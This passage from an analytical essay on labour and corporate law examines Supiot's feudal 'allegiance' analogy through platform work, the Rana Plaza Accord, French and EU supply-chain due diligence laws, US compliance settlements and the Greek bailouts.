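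The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 reverses that burden. Where the facts indicate direction and control, the law must presume an employment relationship, and the platform has to disprove it. A human being must also make any decision to suspend or close an account, even if the worker is genuinely self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The meaning of "direction and control" still depends partly on each country's definitions, so drivers who use the same app may be classified differently in different countries.

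Bogg would be uneasy about that wording. He criticised a British proposal to define employment status by "control", because the domination of programmed workers is harder to see from outside. The French Uber ruling suggests that judges can still find it, since the court inferred subordination from the fares, the app's instructions and the threat of disconnection, without a new concept.

In *Ubérisation, espace public et parties prenantes*, the French researchers Azaïs, Dieuaide and colleagues (2025) argue that Uber drivers are neither disguised employees nor people who have pledged allegiance. A ride notification doesn't oblige a driver to do anything. Uber has to win his consent, so it withholds information, announces bonuses or sends poorer rides. Drawing on long interviews with four drivers and on other surveys, the researchers tentatively distinguish "takers", who accept the platform's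 rules and try to increase their turnover, from "makers", who are experienced enough to choose their rides. Many drivers use several apps and build up private customers.

Many medieval vassals had more than one lord, so drivers' use of several apps doesn't by itself refute the analogy. The drivers' consent is also not very free. Azaïs and colleagues themselves write that drivers work ever longer for fear of running out of work or being disconnected. But their study does undermine the idea that drivers and company are bound by loyalty. A driver who switches apps for a better fare, and whom Uber can drop in turn, depends on the company without being its vassal.

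### Allegiance or bargaining power?

Labour lawyers have long had a simpler explanation for unequal contracts. Otto Kahn-Freund, who helped found the subject in Britain, argued in *Labour and the Law* (1972) that labour law's main purpose was to counteract unequal bargaining power. He also described employment as submission behind the appearance of a contract, so this tradition never assumed that workers and employers traded as equals.

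Zero-hours workers and most Uber drivers accept open-ended terms almost entirely because they lack the bargaining power to get better ones. Calling this allegiance implies that they can expect protection in return, but they don't get it.

A sought-after engineer could leave for a higher salary, yet she answers messages at midnight, worries about her quarterly objectives and admits her shortcomings at the annual interview. Her bargaining power explains her pay but not why she has these kinds of obligations. Her employer also has reason to look after her, because it relies on initiative it can't command. Supiot's concept of allegiance works best for people like her, although they hardly resemble the weak seeking protection from the strong.

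Part of her situation has a more familiar explanation. Mark Freedland, another British labour lawyer, showed in *The Contract of Employment* (1976) that employment contracts have two levels: an exchange of work for pay, and beneath it mutual promises to keep the relationship going. Lasting commitment was thus already part of ordinary employment. Personal subordination was not new either. English workers could go to prison for leaving a job until 1875, and the political scientist Karen Orren argued in *Belated Feudalism* (1991) that American judges enforced an old law of master and servant into the 1930s. Workers who sold a fixed number of hours and owed nothing more may have been a brief exception.

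Bogg at first found Supiot's talk of serfdom and vassalage odd, but came to see "considerable analytical power" in it, mainly because it presents the splitting of companies into chains of contractors as a political change as well as an economic one. He still thinks Supiot exaggerates the decline of law. An Ontario court relied on general legal principles when it refused to enforce a clause that sent an Uber driver to arbitration in the Netherlands, as did the UK Supreme Court when it struck down fees that had priced workers out of employment tribunals. Bogg regards the book as the start of a research project whose claims others should now examine in real workplaces.

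The two explanations also suggest different remedies. More bargaining power could win the engineer a shorter week or a larger bonus without changing her objectives, but in Supiot's account the objectives are the problem. Bogg wants workers' organisations to contest and shape the metrics used to judge work, which will require bargaining power.

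## Who answers for harm in networks of dependent companies and states?

A clothing company in Paris can decide how many shirts a factory in Dhaka sews, at what price and by what date, without owning the factory or employing its workers. The law treats the two companies as separate persons, each with its own property, debts and faults. If the factory burns down, the workers can sue their employer, which may have no money left, but they usually have no claim against the company that placed the orders. Supiot compares this separate legal personality to a firewall, since the lead company keeps the economic power while its supplier carries the liability.

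Supiot regards networks of dependent companies and states as typically feudal. A Fordist manufacturer ran the whole production chain and answered for it, whereas a lead company works through formally independent companies, as a lord works through vassals. In *Confronting the insupportable* (2022, first published in French in 2015), he argues that this bond lets the lord make the vassal answer for decisions that the lord's own terms forced it to make.

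Supiot compares the present with the late nineteenth century, when industrial machines injured growing numbers of workers and courts could seldom find anyone legally at fault. Industrial countries responded with special rules on compensation for workplace accidents, and later with compulsory insurance. Supiot thinks the law now needs a change of similar size, so that those who hold power are again liable for the harm that results from its use.

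### Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Supiot puts the death toll at 1,133. The International Accord (2026), the organisation that grew out of the safety agreement signed after the disaster, counts at least 1,138.

Supiot reports that the labour of making a T-shirt accounts for 0.6 per cent of its price in Western shops, a hundredth of the retailer's margin. On a 20-euro shirt, the labour costs 12 cents and the retailer's margin is 12 euros. Doubling the pay of everyone who made the shirt would cost another 12 cents.

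Survivors of the Rana Plaza collapse and relatives of the dead sued Loblaw, a Canadian retailer that had bought clothes made in the building, but its legal separation from the manufacturer protected it in court. Ontario's courts applied the law of Bangladesh, found no case against Loblaw under it, and dismissed the claim in 2017 and again in 2018. Victims received compensation from a 30-million-dollar fund, but companies chose whether to contribute.

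Legal personality does not protect a brand's reputation, however. Supiot notes that the public blamed the Western companies regardless of the law. He adds that a lead company loses control over how others make its goods as the chain of subcontractors grows. It can also lose its technical skills, so a supplier may become a competitor.

### The three parts of the bond

Three weeks after the collapse, clothing companies and trade unions agreed on the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). Supiot dates it to 15 May, the day the two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed it, although the text is dated 13 May. He finds in the Accord the same three parts as in the modern employment relationship.

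Under the accord, the buying companies monitored their suppliers as a suzerain monitors a vassal. Suppliers had to admit inspectors, make the repairs the inspectors ordered and let trainers into their factories. If a supplier refused, each company that had signed the accord had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Supiot calls this economic banishment, since a factory could lose all these customers at once.

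The suzerain also supports the vassal. The companies promised to negotiate prices and other terms that would make the repairs affordable, and could lend money or pay for the work themselves. They also promised to keep orders with their main suppliers at or above the previous year's level for two years, as long as the business remained commercially viable.

Supiot compares the lead company to a suzerain that shares liability for what its vassal does. He writes that the accord lets a factory's employees turn directly to the lead company instead of their employer. He also treats the accord's shared funding as part of this liability. Each company contributed in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to 500,000 dollars a year.

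The first two parts match the text closely, but the third doesn't. A worker who saw a crack in the wall could complain confidentially to the safety inspector. She could not take a brand to arbitration, because that procedure covered only disputes between the signatories. The accord also gave her no right to damages from a brand if she was hurt in a collapse. The companies had to answer for keeping their own promises, a narrower duty than answering for a supplier's faults.

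Supiot's summary also leaves out most of what the unions did. He describes inspections by a "consortium" of lead companies, but a committee appointed the chief inspector, who had to be independent of companies, unions and factories. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on the committee, and its neutral chair came from the International Labour Organization. A union that thought a brand had broken its promises could go to binding arbitration and have a court in the brand's home country enforce the award. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) praised the commitment but said the arbitration clause needed a specialist's review.

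The clause still worked. In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands that they accused of not making suppliers finish repairs on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. In feudal terms, the vassal's peasants now had a contract with the suzerain that their representatives could enforce. The factories had to submit to the inspections but were not parties to the accord.

The American retailer Gap pulled out of talks on an earlier agreement in 2012 and chose to monitor factories itself, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network that campaigns for garment workers' rights. Gap gave unions no role and did not commit itself to paying suppliers enough to operate safely. This arrangement had control, the first part of Supiot's bond, but not the other two. The accord added support because unions bargained for it, so the accord is poor evidence that lords naturally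 take on such duties along with their power.

### What the accord achieved

IndustriALL reports over 48,000 factory inspections and safety training for more than 2.5 million workers since 2013. The RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body that took over the inspections in 2020, publishes the detailed results. According to the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), inspectors had recorded 156,325 safety problems in 1,773 factories by 30 June 2026 and had confirmed repairs for 81 per cent of the problems, leaving nearly 30,000 without a confirmed repair. Some of these were found recently, but the repair rate is no higher for problems found at a factory's first inspection.

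The number of participating brands has grown from 43 to 300. Together they buy from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employ over 3.4 million people. In 2023, brands and unions renewed the international agreement for three years, with an automatic three-year extension. According to the International Accord's *Over 100 brands sign the Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the Bangladeshi programme runs under an addendum that took effect on 1 November 2023.

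Factory owners now sit on the council's board alongside brands and unions, so the arrangement looks less like vassalage than it did in 2013. But joining is still voluntary, which it would not be under a general law. When the Pakistani agreement came up for renewal, IndustriALL complained that four brands, including Hugo Boss, had indicated they would not sign.

### From control to liability

Supiot argues that the power to control a dependent company brings a duty to look after that company's long-term interests, and that courts could build liability on this duty using rules they already have. He does not want to abolish the ties between companies.

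One of these rules concerns dangerous things. A malting company hired a contractor to demolish a building and remove its contents, and the contractor dumped barley waste that polluted water. In 1993 the Cour de cassation held the company responsible, even though it no longer had the waste, because it knew that barley can ferment dangerously and had not warned the contractor. Supiot would apply the same reasoning to the makers of genetically modified seed and complex financial products, who know the risks better than the buyers do. The rule would help less with Rana Plaza, where the dangerous thing was a building the brands had never owned.

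His other rule makes one person liable for another's acts. Since 1991 French courts have extended it to organisations that direct what their members do, including sports clubs. When a player died in a rugby match and nobody could identify who had caused the death, the club was liable. Supiot argues that a multinational organising a chain of suppliers is in a similar position and should be liable when harm comes from the way the chain works as a whole.

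Supiot's analogy with sports clubs is weaker than he suggests. In 2007 the Cour de cassation held that a club is liable only if one of its members, even an unidentified one, broke the rules of the game. Organising a risky activity is not enough. At Rana Plaza, the people most obviously at fault were known. Supiot replies that a factory owner's fault does not excuse the companies that designed the system. This is reasonable, but a victim would still have to show how a brand's prices or deadlines had contributed to the collapse.

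A French draft reform of 2005 would have made this easier by making anyone who controls the business of an economically dependent company liable for harm connected with that control. Supiot believes it could have made French companies answer for Rana Plaza. Parliament did not adopt it, for fear that companies would move production abroad.

### The French Act and the EU directive

France passed a more modest law on 27 March 2017. Desbarats, a French legal scholar, presents it as a response to the failure of voluntary codes, which the Rana Plaza collapse had exposed. The law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a vigilance plan for identifying and preventing serious risks to people and the environment in its own operations and those of its subsidiaries and established suppliers. Anyone with a legitimate interest can ask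 a court to enforce these duties.

Under the Act, a company is liable for failing in its own duty of vigilance, not for its supplier's faults, and victims have to prove both the failure and that it caused their harm. The Constitutional Council struck out the fines that Parliament had wanted. Courts have nonetheless used the Act. In 2023, a Paris court ordered the French postal company La Poste to draw up a proper map of its risks, after a union sued over working conditions at subcontractors. The court of appeal upheld the order in June 2025.

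The EU adopted a similar directive in 2024, which originally covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and 450 million euros in turnover. It came close to Supiot's three parts. A company had to monitor its suppliers, adapt its own purchasing practices and support smaller partners where necessary. It could be liable for damage its negligence helped cause, but not for damage a supplier caused alone. Unlike the French Act, the directive also provided for public supervisors who could impose fines.

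Lawmakers then cut the directive back before it applied to any company. In December 2025 they agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros in turnover. They also removed the common EU basis for civil liability, so victims must rely on whatever each country's law provides. Member states have until July 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies need not comply until July 2029.

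These laws confirm the feudal diagnosis in one respect. The French parliament can't send inspectors to a factory in Dhaka, but it can order a company in Paris to use its influence there, so the state acts through the lead company as a suzerain acts through a vassal. In *L'imprégnation des branches du Droit par les mécanismes de compliance*, Frison-Roche (2024) classes the Act with other laws that require companies to police themselves. Yet Frison-Roche concludes that the judge holds the balance of the duty of vigilance, and a judge who applies a statute is the kind of guarantor that Supiot associates with government by laws.

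The duty is heteronomous in his sense, because every company above the threshold owes it and none can bargain it away. Much of his other evidence is also heteronomous. He finds the three parts of allegiance in French and European rules on undeclared work, ship chartering and supermarket supplies, but legislatures made many of those rules. Labour law once dealt with the factory in the same way, by accepting that workers were subordinate and attaching duties to the employer's power. The cuts to the directive show how easily a legislature can withdraw such duties.

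### When the lead company becomes a vassal

A company that is a suzerain to its suppliers can itself owe allegiance to a state. Supiot's example is the compliance programme, and he draws on *Deals de justice* (2013), edited by the magistrate Antoine Garapon and the lawyer Pierre Servan-Schreiber. When US authorities suspect a multinational of bribery, tax fraud or breaking an embargo, often in a third country, the company can avoid prosecution and keep its access to the American market by confessing in a detailed statement that it promises never to dispute. It then pays a penalty and reforms its internal controls under an independent monitor whom the prosecutor trusts.

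The French oil company Total went through all three steps in 2013. US authorities accused it of paying about 60 million dollars in bribes to win contracts in Iran. They had jurisdiction partly because its shares were traded in New York. Total agreed to pay 398 million dollars and to accept a monitor for three years. A French court convicted the company over the same affair in 2018 and fined it 500,000 euros.

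Supiot says that nearly all the companies that sign these deals with US prosecutors are foreign. Foreign companies have received many of the largest penalties, but American companies have signed the same kind of deal. Walmart, for example, paid 282 million dollars in 2019 and accepted a monitor for two years. Because US prosecutors also apply the rule to US companies, it looks more like ordinary criminal law, although a French company has had no say in making it.

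It is also unclear what the vassal receives. Total got no help with its business, only relief from a threat the prosecutor had made. Supiot describes American market power as sovereign, because no multinational can resist it without risking economic death. The United States does act as a suzerain when it changes how Total behaves in Iran, since it has to work through the company's own controls, but the relationship involves much more submission than protection.

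France responded in 2016 with its own law, which requires large French companies to run anti-corruption programmes and lets French prosecutors offer similar settlements. When the aircraft maker Airbus agreed to pay 3.6 billion euros over bribery in 2020, more than half went to France, and a French agency rather than an American monitor checked the company's reforms. A state other than the United States could thus take back part of the suzerain's role by passing and enforcing its own law.

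In February 2025 President Trump halted new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law on bribery abroad. The Justice Department resumed them in June under guidelines that give weight to whether bribery has harmed identifiable American companies. It has also restricted the use of compliance monitors and ended some monitorships early. It still reaches settlements, including one in November 2025 in which a Guatemalan telephone company agreed to pay 118 million dollars but was not required to have a monitor.

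Congress had not changed the bribery law, so the difference came from the people enforcing it. That supports Supiot's phrase "government by men" more strongly than the deals he described in 2014 did. A company's legal position now depends more openly on the priorities of particular officials and on whose business it has damaged.

### Lenders and indebted states

In the 2014 lectures Supiot named a third type of allegiance, between international economic organisations and the states they dominate, but lacked the time to discuss it. He had already sketched it in the 2013 article. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has no power over a country until its government asks for a loan and accepts a programme of reforms. The government does so in a letter to the Fund. Supiot calls this letter an act of allegiance because it is not strictly a contract.

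In the same article, he describes EU member states as vassals of a Union that can reach their citizens only through them. This is wrong as a general description, because EU regulations apply directly to people and companies, who have been able to rely on European law in national courts since 1963. The comparison works better for a state that depends on emergency loans.

Greece took three such loans between 2010 and 2018, from the IMF and other eurozone countries. The Troika (the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF) negotiated the conditions and checked whether Greece met them. The programmes required extensive changes to domestic law. In 2012 Greece cut its minimum wage by 22 per cent, and by 32 per cent for workers under 25. In a referendum in July 2015, 61 per cent of voters rejected the lenders' latest terms. Eight days later the government accepted a third programme,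 which required it to agree relevant bills with the lenders before putting them to parliament.

In a 2015 essay, Supiot writes that people will blame the Greek state for worse public health, or the Guinean state for its weakness during the Ebola epidemic, although international lenders had imposed the policies that did the damage. A 2012 decision by the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a treaty on social rights, supports his point. The committee found that cuts to Greek pensions had broken the treaty, and it did not accept the loan agreements as an excuse. It could hold only Greece responsible, because the lenders had not signed the treaty.

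Supiot proposes that lenders who control a country's economic policy should share liability for the harm that policy causes. European law has moved slightly in this direction. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on claims by people who had lost bank deposits under Cyprus's bailout programme. It held that the Commission must respect fundamental rights when it signs bailout agreements and can in principle owe damages if it doesn't, but it rejected these particular claims. The IMF is harder to hold liable because its founding treaty gives it immunity from lawsuits.

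Of all Supiot's examples outside employment, Greece comes closest to a complete feudal bond. It submitted to close supervision and in return received nearly 290 billion euros in loans, which kept the state running. European institutions continued to review its finances after the last programme ended, and will do so until it has repaid three-quarters of what it owes its European lenders. But the cause is again in doubt, because debt was enough to produce this kind of dependence long before anyone governed by numbers in Supiot's sense. After Greece lost a war with the Ottoman Empire in 1897, the great powers set up a commission in Athens that collected certain Greek taxes for foreign creditors.
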